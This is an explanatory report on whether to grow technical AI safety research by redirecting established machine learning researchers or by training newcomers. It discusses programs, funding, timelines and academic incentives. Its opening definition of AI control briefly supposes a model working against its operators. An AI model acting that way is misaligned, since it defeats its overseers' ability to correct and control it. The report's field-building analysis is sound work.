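# Redirecting established machine learning researchers into AI safety or training new ones

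## The two ways to add AI safety researchers

Technical AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. Some researchers study what goes on inside neural networks (interpretability). Others write tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour (evaluations), look for ways to supervise systems whose work people can no longer check by hand (scalable oversight), or design safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its operators (AI control). Most use the methods of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Policy research and advocacy also aim to reduce the risks of AI, but they require different skills.

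The field can gain people in two ways. Organisations can redirect established machine learning researchers, moving some or all of their work into AI safety. Or they can train new researchers, meaning students, engineers and other newcomers who have never led research. Both count as field-building, the usual name for work meant to increase the number or quality of people working on a problem. Some organisations do both. MATS, a research training program with offices in Berkeley, London and Washington, and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, each run one program for newcomers and another for senior people. But money and experienced supervisors are scarce, so somebody has to decide how to divide them between the two approaches.

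### How small the field is

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. That figure includes policy staff, advocates and organisers, so the number of technical researchers is lower, probably in the hundreds. Such a count can also easily miss a university group that works on interpretability without calling it safety.

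Two other figures in the same guide show how imprecise these headcounts are. The nonprofit BlueDot Impact's introductory AI safety courses have reached over 7,000 people, and almost 1,000 of them now hold a full-time role in AI safety. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will go through training programs in 2026. Taken at face value, BlueDot alumni in full-time roles would make up most of the field as it stood in 2025, and the 2026 fellows would outnumber it. Growth since 2025 may explain part of the discrepancy, and the rest is probably due to differences in who is counted. Fellowships are temporary places rather than jobs, one person can hold several in a row, and "AI safety role" can be defined broadly or narrowly.

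Machine learning as a whole has no agreed headcount, so the nearest comparison is the share of AI company employees who work on safety. For Mint's early 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It identified 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3 percent. Although the count included temporary fellows and people who report security bugs for a reward, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called it too low, but none would provide its own figure. The 11,000 presumably include sales, legal and office staff, so safety's share of the research staff alone may be higher. Even if Glass.ai found only a third of the safety staff, the true share would be about one employee in ten. According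 to 80,000 Hours, the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both funding and staff.

### Established and new researchers

In this report, an established researcher is someone who has an independent research record in machine learning but has not worked mainly on safety, usually a professor, senior scientist or research lead. A new researcher is a student or other entrant without an independent research record. A record is independent if the person has chosen research problems, seen them through and taken responsibility for the results, which is different from carrying out an adviser's plan well.

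MATS makes a similar distinction. In August 2026 it opened applications for the MATS Residency, a paid placement of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers. One of its three tracks, Bridge, is for people moving in from adjacent fields. MATS expects Bridge applicants to have an "existing track record that needs redirecting", rather than one they have yet to build.

Many people are close to the boundary between new and established researchers. A late PhD student may have several good papers, but is still new by the definition above because an adviser has usually chosen the broad direction and found the funding. Some postdocs run their own agenda while others work on a senior colleague's grant, so their record is a better guide than their title. MATS nevertheless admits recent PhDs to its Bridge track alongside professors.

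Mid-career engineers are harder to classify as established or new, because someone with fifteen years of experience may never have framed a research question. Anthropic lists staff-level engineers (a rank above senior engineer) with professors and technical founders as candidates for the Anthropic Residency, its program for "established technical leaders". But the ARENA bootcamp is also for engineers who want to move into alignment work, and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), one person's directory of programs, describes it as preparation for the research programs. The same engineer could sensibly apply to both. Here, an engineer without a research record counts as a new researcher, though one who needs less coursework than a student. The Residency also doesn't require a background in machine learning, so a physics professor could enter it as an established researcher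 who is new to machine learning.

Whether recent PhDs are counted as redirected or trained can bias the comparison. A recent PhD gives up little by changing subject, while a professor may put grants, doctoral students and a reputation at risk. Counting recent PhDs as redirected therefore makes redirecting look quick and easy, while counting them as trained makes training seem to produce skilled people in months.

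### How redirecting works

Redirecting starts with contact: a talk, a workshop, a conversation with a colleague who already works on safety. Interest follows if the researcher comes to think that the problem is real and that their own skills bear on it. Then comes a first project, often a collaboration small enough to abandon. The last step is a lasting change of work, in which the researcher's grant applications, hiring and students' topics move too. People drop out at every step, and the losses multiply. If one researcher in ten became interested, one in five of those started a project and half of those stayed, a thousand contacts would yield ten redirected researchers. (The rates are invented; only the multiplication matters.)

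Formal programs mostly help researchers who are already interested in AI safety. *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*, MATS's description of its three Residency tracks, lists the expected hurdles as too little time to work out what would be useful, no visible record in AI safety, and too few contacts. Newcomers on the Bridge track therefore begin with an orientation week and a "Translation Sprint", presumably an exercise in restating what they know as safety problems. About every twelve weeks, at the end of each block of research, residents submit the evidence they have produced to a panel of MATS staff and advisers for assessment. A placement desk introduces Bridge residents to employers and collaborators. Residents are paid $155,000 to $285,000 a year, and the three tracks together take at most 30 residents a year.

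The Anthropic Residency is shorter than the MATS residency and pays more. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, at the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and each resident gets a mentor, time for self-study and a computing budget. Anthropic wants people who intend to work full time on making AI safe and beneficial, though its stated goal is a little broader, for residents to be able to continue in "AI research" there or elsewhere after the placement. Both programs are too new to have results. The first MATS residents start in early 2027, and applications for the Anthropic round close on November 22, 2026.

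### How training works

A new researcher usually first learns about AI safety through a university group, a reading list or a short course such as BlueDot's. They then take university classes in machine learning or attend a bootcamp. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, teaches the technical skills in four to five weeks and pays for travel and lodging. Applicants need to know Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability.

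New researchers train mainly by doing supervised research. The main MATS program gives each fellow twelve weeks of full-time work with a mentor. LASR Labs, in London, puts small teams on one project for thirteen weeks and expects them to publish the results. The Anthropic Fellows Program offers four months of funding and mentorship to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience", and according to a notice to students from USC Viterbi, an engineering school, applicants don't need a PhD, earlier machine learning work or published papers. After the main MATS program, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months before moving on to a job or a doctorate. MATS accepted roughly 80 percent of those who applied for the extension in recent cohorts.

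Training programs have plenty of applicants. cleverhack cites acceptance rates of 3 to 10 percent at the selective full-time programs and about 1.6 percent at the Anthropic Fellows Program. Their organizers mainly have to choose well among people who already want to join. Redirecting established researchers often has to start earlier, with people who haven't applied to a program and are content where they are.

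The training route can also be quicker than its reputation suggests. Someone who won a place at every stage and never had to wait could complete ARENA, MATS and the extension in about ten to sixteen months, which is within the range of a Bridge residency. The doctorate makes training slow because it takes four to six years. However, someone who takes the faster route will have perhaps a year of research experience and will usually still need a supervisor.

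### Whole and partial moves

Established researchers can make safety their main work (full conversion) or only part of it (a partial shift). In a partial shift, a professor with five projects might redirect one of them to safety. Five such professors would together spend as many hours on safety as one full-time researcher. They may contribute more than that researcher if they bring doctoral students with them, or less if they only add a new introduction about safety to a paper on their usual subject.

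Partial shifts are easy to overlook. The 80,000 Hours count includes only people who work on AI risk full time, so it would exclude the five professors. Programs also tend to favor full conversion. The Bridge track normally expects full-time leave, often a sabbatical, and MATS considers part-time arrangements case by case.

Changing topic is also different from changing employer. A professor can move into safety research without leaving their post, and a scientist at an AI company can transfer from a team that makes models more capable to one that studies their failures. An engineer can also join a company known for its concern with safety and work only on the product. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, but according to Mint, the company replied that safety runs through all its key teams and that the number "materially understates" how many people have the job of reducing risk.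 On either account, an employer's name is weak evidence of what a person works on. The distinction also affects the switching cost, which is the money, time and lost output that a change of subject requires. Someone who changes topic without changing employer keeps their salary, colleagues and standing, and loses mainly time.

### Timelines and counterfactual effect

Arguments over the two routes depend heavily on two ideas. The first is timelines, the field's term for estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. After it arrives, new safety research by humans would matter much less, because AI systems would do most of the research or the important decisions would already have been made. People with short timelines think transformative AI is likely within a few years, while other forecasts put it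 decades later.

Suppose a student starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 and a professor spends the same year changing subject. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the professor will have done two years of independent safety research and the student three years of apprenticeship. If it arrives in 2045, the professor will have done seventeen years of independent research and the student thirteen, a relatively small difference. Some people already plan their lives around when transformative AI might arrive. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic on AI risk where a researcher at a software company said she was questioning her plans for a PhD.

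The second idea, counterfactual effect, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. Another guest at the picnic, Matthew Khoriaty, had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship at a third of the pay with Pivotal, an AI safety nonprofit. If he would otherwise have gone to Amazon, Pivotal can take credit for his move. But he told Marketplace that the world was at risk and that he wanted to reduce that risk, so he might well have found another safety fellowship within months, in which case Pivotal changed little except when he started. MATS asks applicants what they would do if they didn't get into the Residency.

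A whole program's impact depends on how much it raised participants' chances of joining the field, which nobody observes. 80,000 Hours supposes that BlueDot's courses made each of its nearly 1,000 alumni in safety roles about 10 percent more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. If the figure were 2 percent, the total would be nearly 20. The guide presents the 10 percent as a modest assumption, which it may be, but it isn't a measurement, and the guide's survey evidence doesn't provide one. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, surveyed a few hundred people already working on the problem, and over 60 percent named a particular field-building project among the most important influences on their path. The survey relied on their accounts of their own motives and had no comparison group. 80,000 Hours also counts itself among the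 field-builders whose work the guide recommends.

### What decides between the routes

Most of the disagreement over whether to redirect established researchers or train new ones is about five questions. The first is how many established researchers would move and how much it would cost to recruit them, since the most valuable ones also have the most to give up. The second is how much of their skill would carry over, since a professor who has to start again as a beginner costs more than a new student. The third is how long they would stay, since a researcher who publishes one safety paper and returns to earlier work costs nearly as much to recruit as one who stays for a decade. The fourth is whether the field has enough experienced people to supervise new researchers. If it doesn't, another hundred students may add less than five more supervisors, some of whom could only come from the established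 researchers. The fifth is how much time is left before transformative AI, which determines whether a student who starts now will have any years of independent research to contribute.

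## The case for redirecting established researchers

The main argument for redirecting established researchers is that it produces useful safety work soonest. It runs as follows:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, so safety research is worth most if people do it soon.
2. Learning to do independent research takes years.
3. Established machine learning researchers have already spent those years, and most of their skill applies to AI safety.
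4. Redirecting them therefore yields useful work sooner than training newcomers does.

The conclusion also depends on enough established researchers being willing to move at a price the field can afford. The arrival date of transformative AI is a forecast that nobody can check until it is too late to act on the answer. Researchers can test the other premises by measuring how long newcomers take to produce independent work, how much output people lose when they change subject, and how many would change if asked.

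### The speed argument

*Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, written in early 2025 after a workshop for organizers in Berkeley, bases a deadline on short timelines, set at the point when AI systems can do 99 percent of the jobs that people now do remotely, including safety research. The guide relies on two forecasters for the date. Ajeya Cotra's median estimate in late 2023 was 13 years, but she had since written that AI was progressing almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take experts several hours. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance at 50 percent by the end of 2027. He also gave a 19 percent chance that it would happen in 2025, which it did not.

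The guide recommends that groups favor graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute meaningfully within two to three years. It advises organizers to send professors funding opportunities, invite them to speak, and visit their office hours if they don't answer emails. Organizers can refer anyone who wants to know more to Arkose, which holds calls with researchers interested in AI safety. The guide suggests that students with technical skills who couldn't contribute to technical safety within three years might do better in AI governance. But it also recommends that groups plan for their own survival, in case timelines turn out longer. The guide supports redirecting established researchers only in part, because it judges people by how soon they could contribute, and many graduate students meet that standard without an independent research record.

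A stricter version of the argument nearly rules out recruiting undergraduates. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is five years away, a first-year student who completes a four-year degree and then a five-year doctorate will finish four years too late. Outreach to existing researchers could still help in time. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. The commenter expects AI to outdo top experts by 2028 and would already spend less on the early stages of recruitment. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of recent writing on hiring, also finds that AI progress is shifting demand toward senior people.

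Others dispute how long newcomers need. Another participant in the same discussion had often seen people, even university students, do useful work within a year of first getting involved, and thought short timelines mainly weakened the case for outreach to high schools. A reader of the 2025 guide replied that people with little experience had often produced some of the field's best work, and that over two years undergraduates would often look more promising than graduate students. These are impressions, and people are more likely to remember exceptional newcomers. But even the guide says that technical AI safety is quicker to learn than physics because there is less to study, which helps students as well as professors.

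Established researchers have a large head start only if the skill that takes years to learn is judgment (which questions are worth asking, when to abandon a project) rather than knowledge of the subject. Participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while the judgment and contacts that senior roles require take years or decades. But they were talking about generalist roles such as operations and management. *AI safety needs great engineers*, written by an Anthropic employee in 2021, made a similar claim about engineering. It said the big safety labs would immediately want to interview anyone who could write a substantial addition to a major machine learning library. Employers with vacancies are a good source on whom they want to hire, but neither article measured research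 output. There is also some reason to doubt the head start, because scientists' papers tend to have less impact the further the scientists move from their earlier work (the pivot penalty).

### Who should move

Leopold Aschenbrenner also called for established researchers from inside an AI company. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), he estimated that about 300 people were doing alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), against perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers. At OpenAI, about 7 of some 400 employees were on the team working on how to align systems smarter than people. Aschenbrenner considered alignment a machine learning problem that researchers could increasingly study by experiment, so he thought excellent machine learning researchers could multiply the amount and quality of the work.

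*Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's announcement of a new team in July 2023, made the same case. OpenAI set itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far. It told people who had succeeded in machine learning but never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch". (Aschenbrenner contributed to the announcement, so the two sources are hardly independent.) The encyclopedia article *Leopold Aschenbrenner* cites a CNBC report from May 2024 that OpenAI had dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. This is little evidence of how well the people who switched did their work, but it does show the risk that a company will redirect researchers into safety and later reassign them.

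How much machine learning talent helps also depends on what kind of problem alignment is. In a debate under PabloAMC's post *The role of academia in AI Safety* (2022), Simon Skade expected AGI to differ a good deal from the machine learning systems of the time, and thought the field needed a few exceptional people with a deep understanding of alignment more than it needed many good researchers. PabloAMC answered that deep learning looked like the only viable route to AGI, in which case work on existing systems would carry over. Much current safety work consists of experiments on large neural networks, which supports PabloAMC's view, at least for the problems people are now working on.

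*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* is aimed more broadly, at mid-career professionals of many kinds. It criticizes fellowships for requiring people with established careers to quit their jobs for about three months, at much lower pay and with no job guaranteed afterwards. Under its alternative, recruiters would pick people by their track record and invite them to a short workshop. Those who wanted to change career would get a grant, and then help finding a cofounder or a team. The model is Praxis, an event whose organizers went through a decade of debating results, invited the best debaters directly, and gave them some reading and two days of talks. The post raises the question of whether the same approach could work for mathematicians and physicists.

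According to the same post, newcomers could learn enough about AI safety from about a week of reading and a weekend workshop. That may be true for the communications, operations and management roles the post mostly concerns, but it would be a bold claim about research. One commenter agreed that people in operations might need only the basics at first, but argued that most people need help to get past a shallow understanding of an unfamiliar way of thinking. The commenter also thought a difficult route into the field might usefully select for commitment, though it would exclude some committed people with families. *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggests, as a compromise, more low-risk ways for applicants and organizations to try each other out before either commits.

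Governments are recruiting established researchers too, mostly without asking them to change jobs. The Alignment Project, a grant program from the UK's AI Security Institute, invites applications from researchers in many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". The UK government launched the program in July 2025 with over £15 million, and listed computing resources alongside the funding. Total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, by the time the institute announced the first 60 grants.

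### Students, laboratories and credibility

A professor who switches to AI safety can offer new doctoral students safety projects, a laboratory and computing power, and can supervise them, which would help with the field's shortage of supervisors. Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, argued in reply to PabloAMC that universities have a great deal of talent and money, and that it is worth trying to draw both toward alignment.

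But most of this leverage takes time. Existing students are partway through other projects, and existing grants usually pay for work the professor has already promised. The full effect may come only when new students and grants have replaced the old ones, which could take most of the length of a doctorate. If transformative AI is three years away, a professor's own work may matter more than the laboratory's. The leverage argument is therefore strongest on somewhat longer timelines, where the speed argument is weaker.

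Established researchers may also make AI safety more respectable. PabloAMC's case for universities was partly that the public relies on them to tell science from quackery. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) provides some evidence from inside universities. Its author, Marius Hobbhahn, was then a doctoral student in Tübingen and now runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research. He had 100 to 200 conversations, ranging from brief chats to invited talks, mostly with PhD students. Many worried that safety research would damage their careers because they might not be able to publish it. Pointing to academics who already worked on safety, such as Jacob Steinhardt and Sam Bowman, helped somewhat, and people often cared most about how to combine safety with an academic career.

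Hobbhahn also found the conversations easier than they had been three years earlier, and thought the presence of respected academics was one reason. But over the same period AI systems had improved, safety researchers had become better at explaining the risks, and Hobbhahn had gained practice and a more senior position, so it is hard to know how much the academics helped. It is still plausible that they did, and if so, the first few professors in a department to take up safety work would contribute more than their own research.

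### Taking effort away from capabilities research

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. When someone leaves it for safety, safety gains a researcher and capabilities research may lose one, but the proportional effect on safety is much larger because the field is smaller. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* illustrated this by supposing that there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. Moving 100 people would then increase safety effort by 10 percent and reduce capabilities effort by 1 percent. If each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress in either field, nearly all the benefit comes from the addition to safety. With Aschenbrenner's estimates for 2023, moving 100 people would have increased safety effort by a third and reduced capabilities effort by 0.1 percent.

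Employers also hire replacements. As a made-up example, suppose a company takes six months to replace a departing scientist, and the replacement does 90 percent as much work. The company loses about eight months of the scientist's work over the first two years, and a tenth of each year's work after that. If the replacement comes from a competitor, the competitor has to hire as well, and the chain may end with someone who would otherwise not have worked in AI. With the industry growing as fast as 80,000 Hours reports, most companies probably refill these posts.

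The argument is stronger for the few people who matter most to progress. If about 1,000 researchers were responsible for most advances in general AI capabilities, moving 100 of them would cut that effort by a tenth until they were replaced, and good replacements would be hard to find. Replacement is also less of a concern with professors, who can change topic without leaving their posts, so nobody is hired to finish the old project. But many professors do work that has little to do with the largest AI systems, and stopping it would probably slow AI very little.

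The most ambitious plan is to recruit capabilities researchers everywhere, one conversation at a time, until alignment is solved or most AI research is about safety. Supporters hope that capabilities work could lose prestige, as jobs at fossil fuel companies have despite the pay. But ten hours of conversation with each of 100,000 researchers would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work, from a field that had a little over a thousand full-time people in 2025. The field also couldn't supervise so many newcomers. Recruiting a few hundred influential researchers is more realistic, but they would have to give up the best-paid and most interesting jobs.

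Some moves into safety may even speed AI up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a standard alignment technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful as products. Another commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to get people working on AI risk, and that those efforts may have done more harm than good if the companies count against them. A reply objected that, by the same reasoning, those efforts should get credit for the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risk. Neither commenter can observe what would have happened without those companies. For most researchers, I would judge the move by the safety work it produces and treat any slowdown in capabilities research as a small bonus.

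### Putting influential people off

Clumsy outreach to a student may lose the field one recruit, but a professor who comes away thinking that AI safety is science fiction will go on teaching students, reviewing papers and advising on grants. In Hobbhahn's experience, postdocs and professors were the quickest to dismiss the subject, though he spoke to only a handful of professors and some were intrigued. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* similarly found that researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. Hobbhahn suggests that senior academics were more dismissive because they owe their status to their present field, have watched earlier waves of AI hype collapse, and were talking to a doctoral student.

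The speed argument is a poor way to recruit established researchers. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* covers conversations with 97 AI researchers. Three-quarters thought humanity would eventually build something like AGI, but only about a third of that group expected it within 50 years, and more expected it to take 50 to 200. The interviews are several years old, and opinions have probably shifted since. Even so, a funder who believes in short timelines may be trying to hire someone who doesn't, and telling that person there are three years left is unlikely to help. When another reader suggested telling academics not to make 20-year plans, Hobbhahn replied that most people would think you were crazy.

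Hobbhahn advises beginning with a technical problem, such as how to understand what a neural network is doing, and leaving human extinction until people ask or the conversation gets there. Researchers responded best to suggestions close to their own work. Someone in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might study how to design the rewards. Hobbhahn sent papers because academics tended not to take blog posts seriously, and stopped trying to convert people, aiming instead to explain why some researchers were worried. This advice rests on one person's experience, without a comparison group, but it is easy to follow and seems unlikely to do much harm. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* similarly sorts alignment questions by academic discipline and suggests that readers go straight to their own.

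### Safety work in name only

Recruiting academics without the alarming arguments may also attract people who never accept them. *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety* says it is unnecessary to persuade senior researchers of longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority) before offering them an interesting problem. But researchers who aren't convinced may do what they would have done anyway and call it safety. Hobbhahn often found academics more interested in making their topic sound like AI safety than in changing it, and admits to having done the same. Byrnes predicted that a university given money for a chair in AGI safety would spend it on its professors' existing work and mention AGI safety in the press release.

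Byrnes's answer was to fund specific projects led by specific people, which a funder can judge on their merits. A researcher's motives then matter less, provided the funder can tell a useful project from existing work relabeled as safety research. In the same debate, Jaime Sevilla proposed that people who understand the risks create the equivalent of ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that gave computer vision a common target, and that academics build the equivalent of AlexNet, the neural network that won it decisively in 2012.

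That works only where somebody can state the problem well. Lukas Gloor, another participant, warned that simplifying problems to suit academics could mislead them into thinking alignment was easier than it is, and Skade added that the pressure to publish would push them toward whatever they could finish quickly. So conviction probably matters little for a researcher testing a proposed safeguard against a clear standard, but much more for a professor who will choose the questions, because a funder has less to check the work against and the professor has strong reasons to return to familiar topics. Unfortunately, established researchers are worth recruiting largely because they can choose good questions.

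## The case for training new researchers

A funder can also start with people who already worry about AI and teach them to do research. Supporters say that newcomers cost less to support and have not yet committed to another subject. They also say that programs can pick the most motivated applicants, who may then spend a whole career on safety. Most of these supporters run student groups or fund them. They are often defending field-building in general, and some of their arguments apply equally to professors.

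### People who have not chosen a subject

University students have to choose a career anyway, and the post *AI safety university groups* points out that most of them, even among those interested in AI, have never heard of AI safety. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv describe the 2024–25 academic year at Georgia Tech's student group. They write that it is hard to get college students to give time to a cause without promising them something, usually a lot of money after graduation. They favor first-year students because most haven't fully decided what they want to do.

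Research on scientists gives the argument some support. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in the decade before 2013, when they say deep learning took over the field. They measured how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones. Researchers who had been more successful, or who worked in established teams, changed more slowly. After 2013, each additional ten points of similarity, on a 100-point scale, was associated with a citation rank about one to two percentile points lower, but also with more papers. If successful researchers were slow to follow a change that their own field rewarded, they will probably be slower to take up safety, where the rewards are less certain.

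Bao and colleagues, however, compared established researchers with one another, not with newcomers. They also mention a counterexample, in which senior geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than junior ones, perhaps because they had less to lose. The evidence on age itself is weak. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) reports that after new library cataloguing rules moved some journals, scientists earlier in their careers were only slightly more likely to cite the moved journals than those later in theirs. Cui and colleagues found in 2026 that scientists rely more on older ideas as their careers go on. A critique, *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), objects that their paper measured the time since a person's first publication, not age directly. A researcher's standing and commitments probably matter more than their age, and students have little standing and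 few commitments.

University groups can interest many students in AI safety, but many of them don't stay involved. The Georgia Tech group received over 160 applications for its six-week introductory course, but fewer than 20 percent of participants became engaged members. Organizers at the University of British Columbia hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety, and more than 50 joined their programs in the first year. They nevertheless describe the effect on careers as "significant but not huge" in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*.

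New researchers who stay in the field may work in it for longer than established ones. Someone who starts at 25 could work on safety for 40 years before retiring at 65, while someone who switches at 50 could for 15. But the extra 25 years only count if human research still matters by then. If transformative AI arrives in 15 years, both will have worked on safety for the same length of time, and the older researcher will have started with more skill.

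### Cost and motivation

Newcomers are cheaper to fund, and published pay shows roughly by how much. The Pivotal fellowship pays about $65,000 a year, so one MATS resident's salary would cover two to four fellows. This comparison leaves out supervisors' time and the newcomers who drop out. If only one fellow in four became an independent researcher, funding newcomers would save nothing.

Expert attention may also be scarcer than money in the field. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people can find and vet projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the shortage. But if it is right, the field should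 care less about what a researcher costs and more about how much expert attention each one needs. Training programs need fairly little of grantmakers' attention, because one grant can pay for a hundred fellows whom the program selects, but supervisors' time is harder to save.

Training programs also turn away most of their applicants, so they can select for concern about the problem as well as ability. The Georgia Tech organizers, for instance, want to keep research places for the "most value aligned" undergraduates. People who came to AI safety because of the risks have less reason to relabel earlier work as safety research, and new researchers have no earlier work to relabel. But applicants can learn what selectors want to hear, and a safety fellowship now looks good to AI companies that pay well. An application essay is therefore weaker evidence of motivation than a professor's decision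 to give up a grant to change subject.

### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, makes the broadest case in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (capacity building is another name for field-building). She argues that you nearly double your lifetime impact if you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do safety work for the rest of their life, instead of spending that time on safety work yourself. She says the argument depends on how good your own work would have been and on how easily you can persuade people as talented as you are, and her evidence is mostly about persuasion.

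The case for training new researchers rests mainly on a 2023 survey by Bergal's team at Coefficient, which 80,000 Hours cites. The team asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. University groups came first with 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 percent and effective altruism conferences with 12 percent. Bergal warns that the team found respondents partly through field-building organizations, that respondents may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking, and that the answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022.

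The survey also has no comparison group, so it can't show how many students heard the same talks and did something else. University groups feature prominently partly because the field was recruiting there. If organizers had spent those years visiting professors, more respondents might have named those visits.

Bergal also tells the stories of several people she considers successful, and admits she chose these stories partly for effect. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, nearly took a job in finance after his degree, but instead did three AI safety internships in a year. Hobbhahn got a copy of *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015, and began safety research on the side in 2022. He says Apollo Research, which he founded, wouldn't exist without MATS.

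Others describe a smaller effect. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient, thinks knowing people in Oxford who took AI safety seriously sped her up by perhaps six months, although it also led her to a fellowship. Her colleague Julian Hazell says he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway. For someone like that, a program adds months of work and some skill, so the multiplier is much smaller than if it added a whole career.

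Coefficient Giving has backed the argument with a good deal of money. Bergal's team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and has 11 staff, a third of the organization's AI grantmakers. Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion in total that year (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026), so the team accounted for roughly 15 percent. Bergal thinks many of the people the larger safety organizations are now hiring could found or help start field-building organizations, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, told her he didn't know how many of them could do this, but that those who could should strongly consider it. He also said that anyone who followed a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days would have been badly wrong.

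This reasoning applies to professors as well as students, since persuading a professor also adds a researcher, and a more skilled one. Bergal herself wants workshops for academics and programs for mid-career professionals as well as retreats for university students. The multiplier favors newcomers only if they are so much easier to persuade, or stay in the field so much longer, that they make up for the years they spend learning.

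### What academic careers reward

Another argument for training newcomers is that universities reward established academics for the wrong things. In the debate under PabloAMC's post, Simon Skade complained that the pressure to publish rewards quick results on current systems, when safety needs a deep understanding of the central difficulties. He thought universities might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needed a solution in 10.

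Studies of machine learning support part of this argument. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson, who concluded that when only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, scientists do best to make small improvements to proven methods. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with computer scientists about how they used rankings of language models. All three who worked on language processing said reviewers expected comparisons with the best current models. Those who studied how people use computers, or systems and privacy, felt no such pressure. Funders can also be cautious. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores.

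A professor could publish work labelled safety research for years and do little for safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how this can happen with a popular safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). If scores rise with general ability, researchers can improve them simply by making the model more capable. Early work on how well models cope with corrupted inputs used measures that corrected for general ability, but later work gradually stopped using them.

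PabloAMC replied that Skade was exaggerating. He argued that universities ask for well-defined problems and concrete solutions, which the field needed, and that writing papers forces researchers to produce them and brings quick feedback. Some academics would chase whatever was easy to measure, but he thought that was better than being unable to measure much progress at all. Safety research outside the journals has weaknesses too. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalog of 195 safety benchmarks, found that 36 percent had appeared only as preprints, without peer review, including AdvBench, which had over 2,600 citations. Flaws can spread widely before peer review, although the catalog doesn't show that reviewers would have found them.

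The record of academic research is mixed as well. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had made much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers step by step. Jaime Sevilla answered that SHAP and LIME, two of the best-known methods in the broader field of interpretability, came from universities.

Even if Skade is right about universities, that doesn't show that newcomers are better. A newcomer who takes the usual route through a doctorate faces the same reviewers as a tenured professor but, unlike the professor, usually can't survive a few years without papers. In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), one interviewee said that other students could publish three papers a year while a student trying to deploy a useful system might spend months on engineering with no clear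 route to a paper. Another had added trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers. Skade's argument better supports doing safety research outside universities, or protecting academics from the pressure to publish, than favoring young researchers.

### Training students for longer timelines

Yixiong and Parv planned to spend less time teaching new undergraduates, partly because they thought transformative AI might arrive soon. They estimated that a good first-year student needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for industry, while most graduate students only need to refocus their research. In the comments, an organizer at the University of Chicago disagreed. The organizer's group gives beginners their first research experience, which the organizer thought could get them a job in AI safety about a year sooner, though the path would probably still take more than three years. That would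 be too late if transformative AI arrived in 2027. But student groups have much more influence if it is at least five years away, so the organizer thought they should plan for that case even if they expected it sooner.

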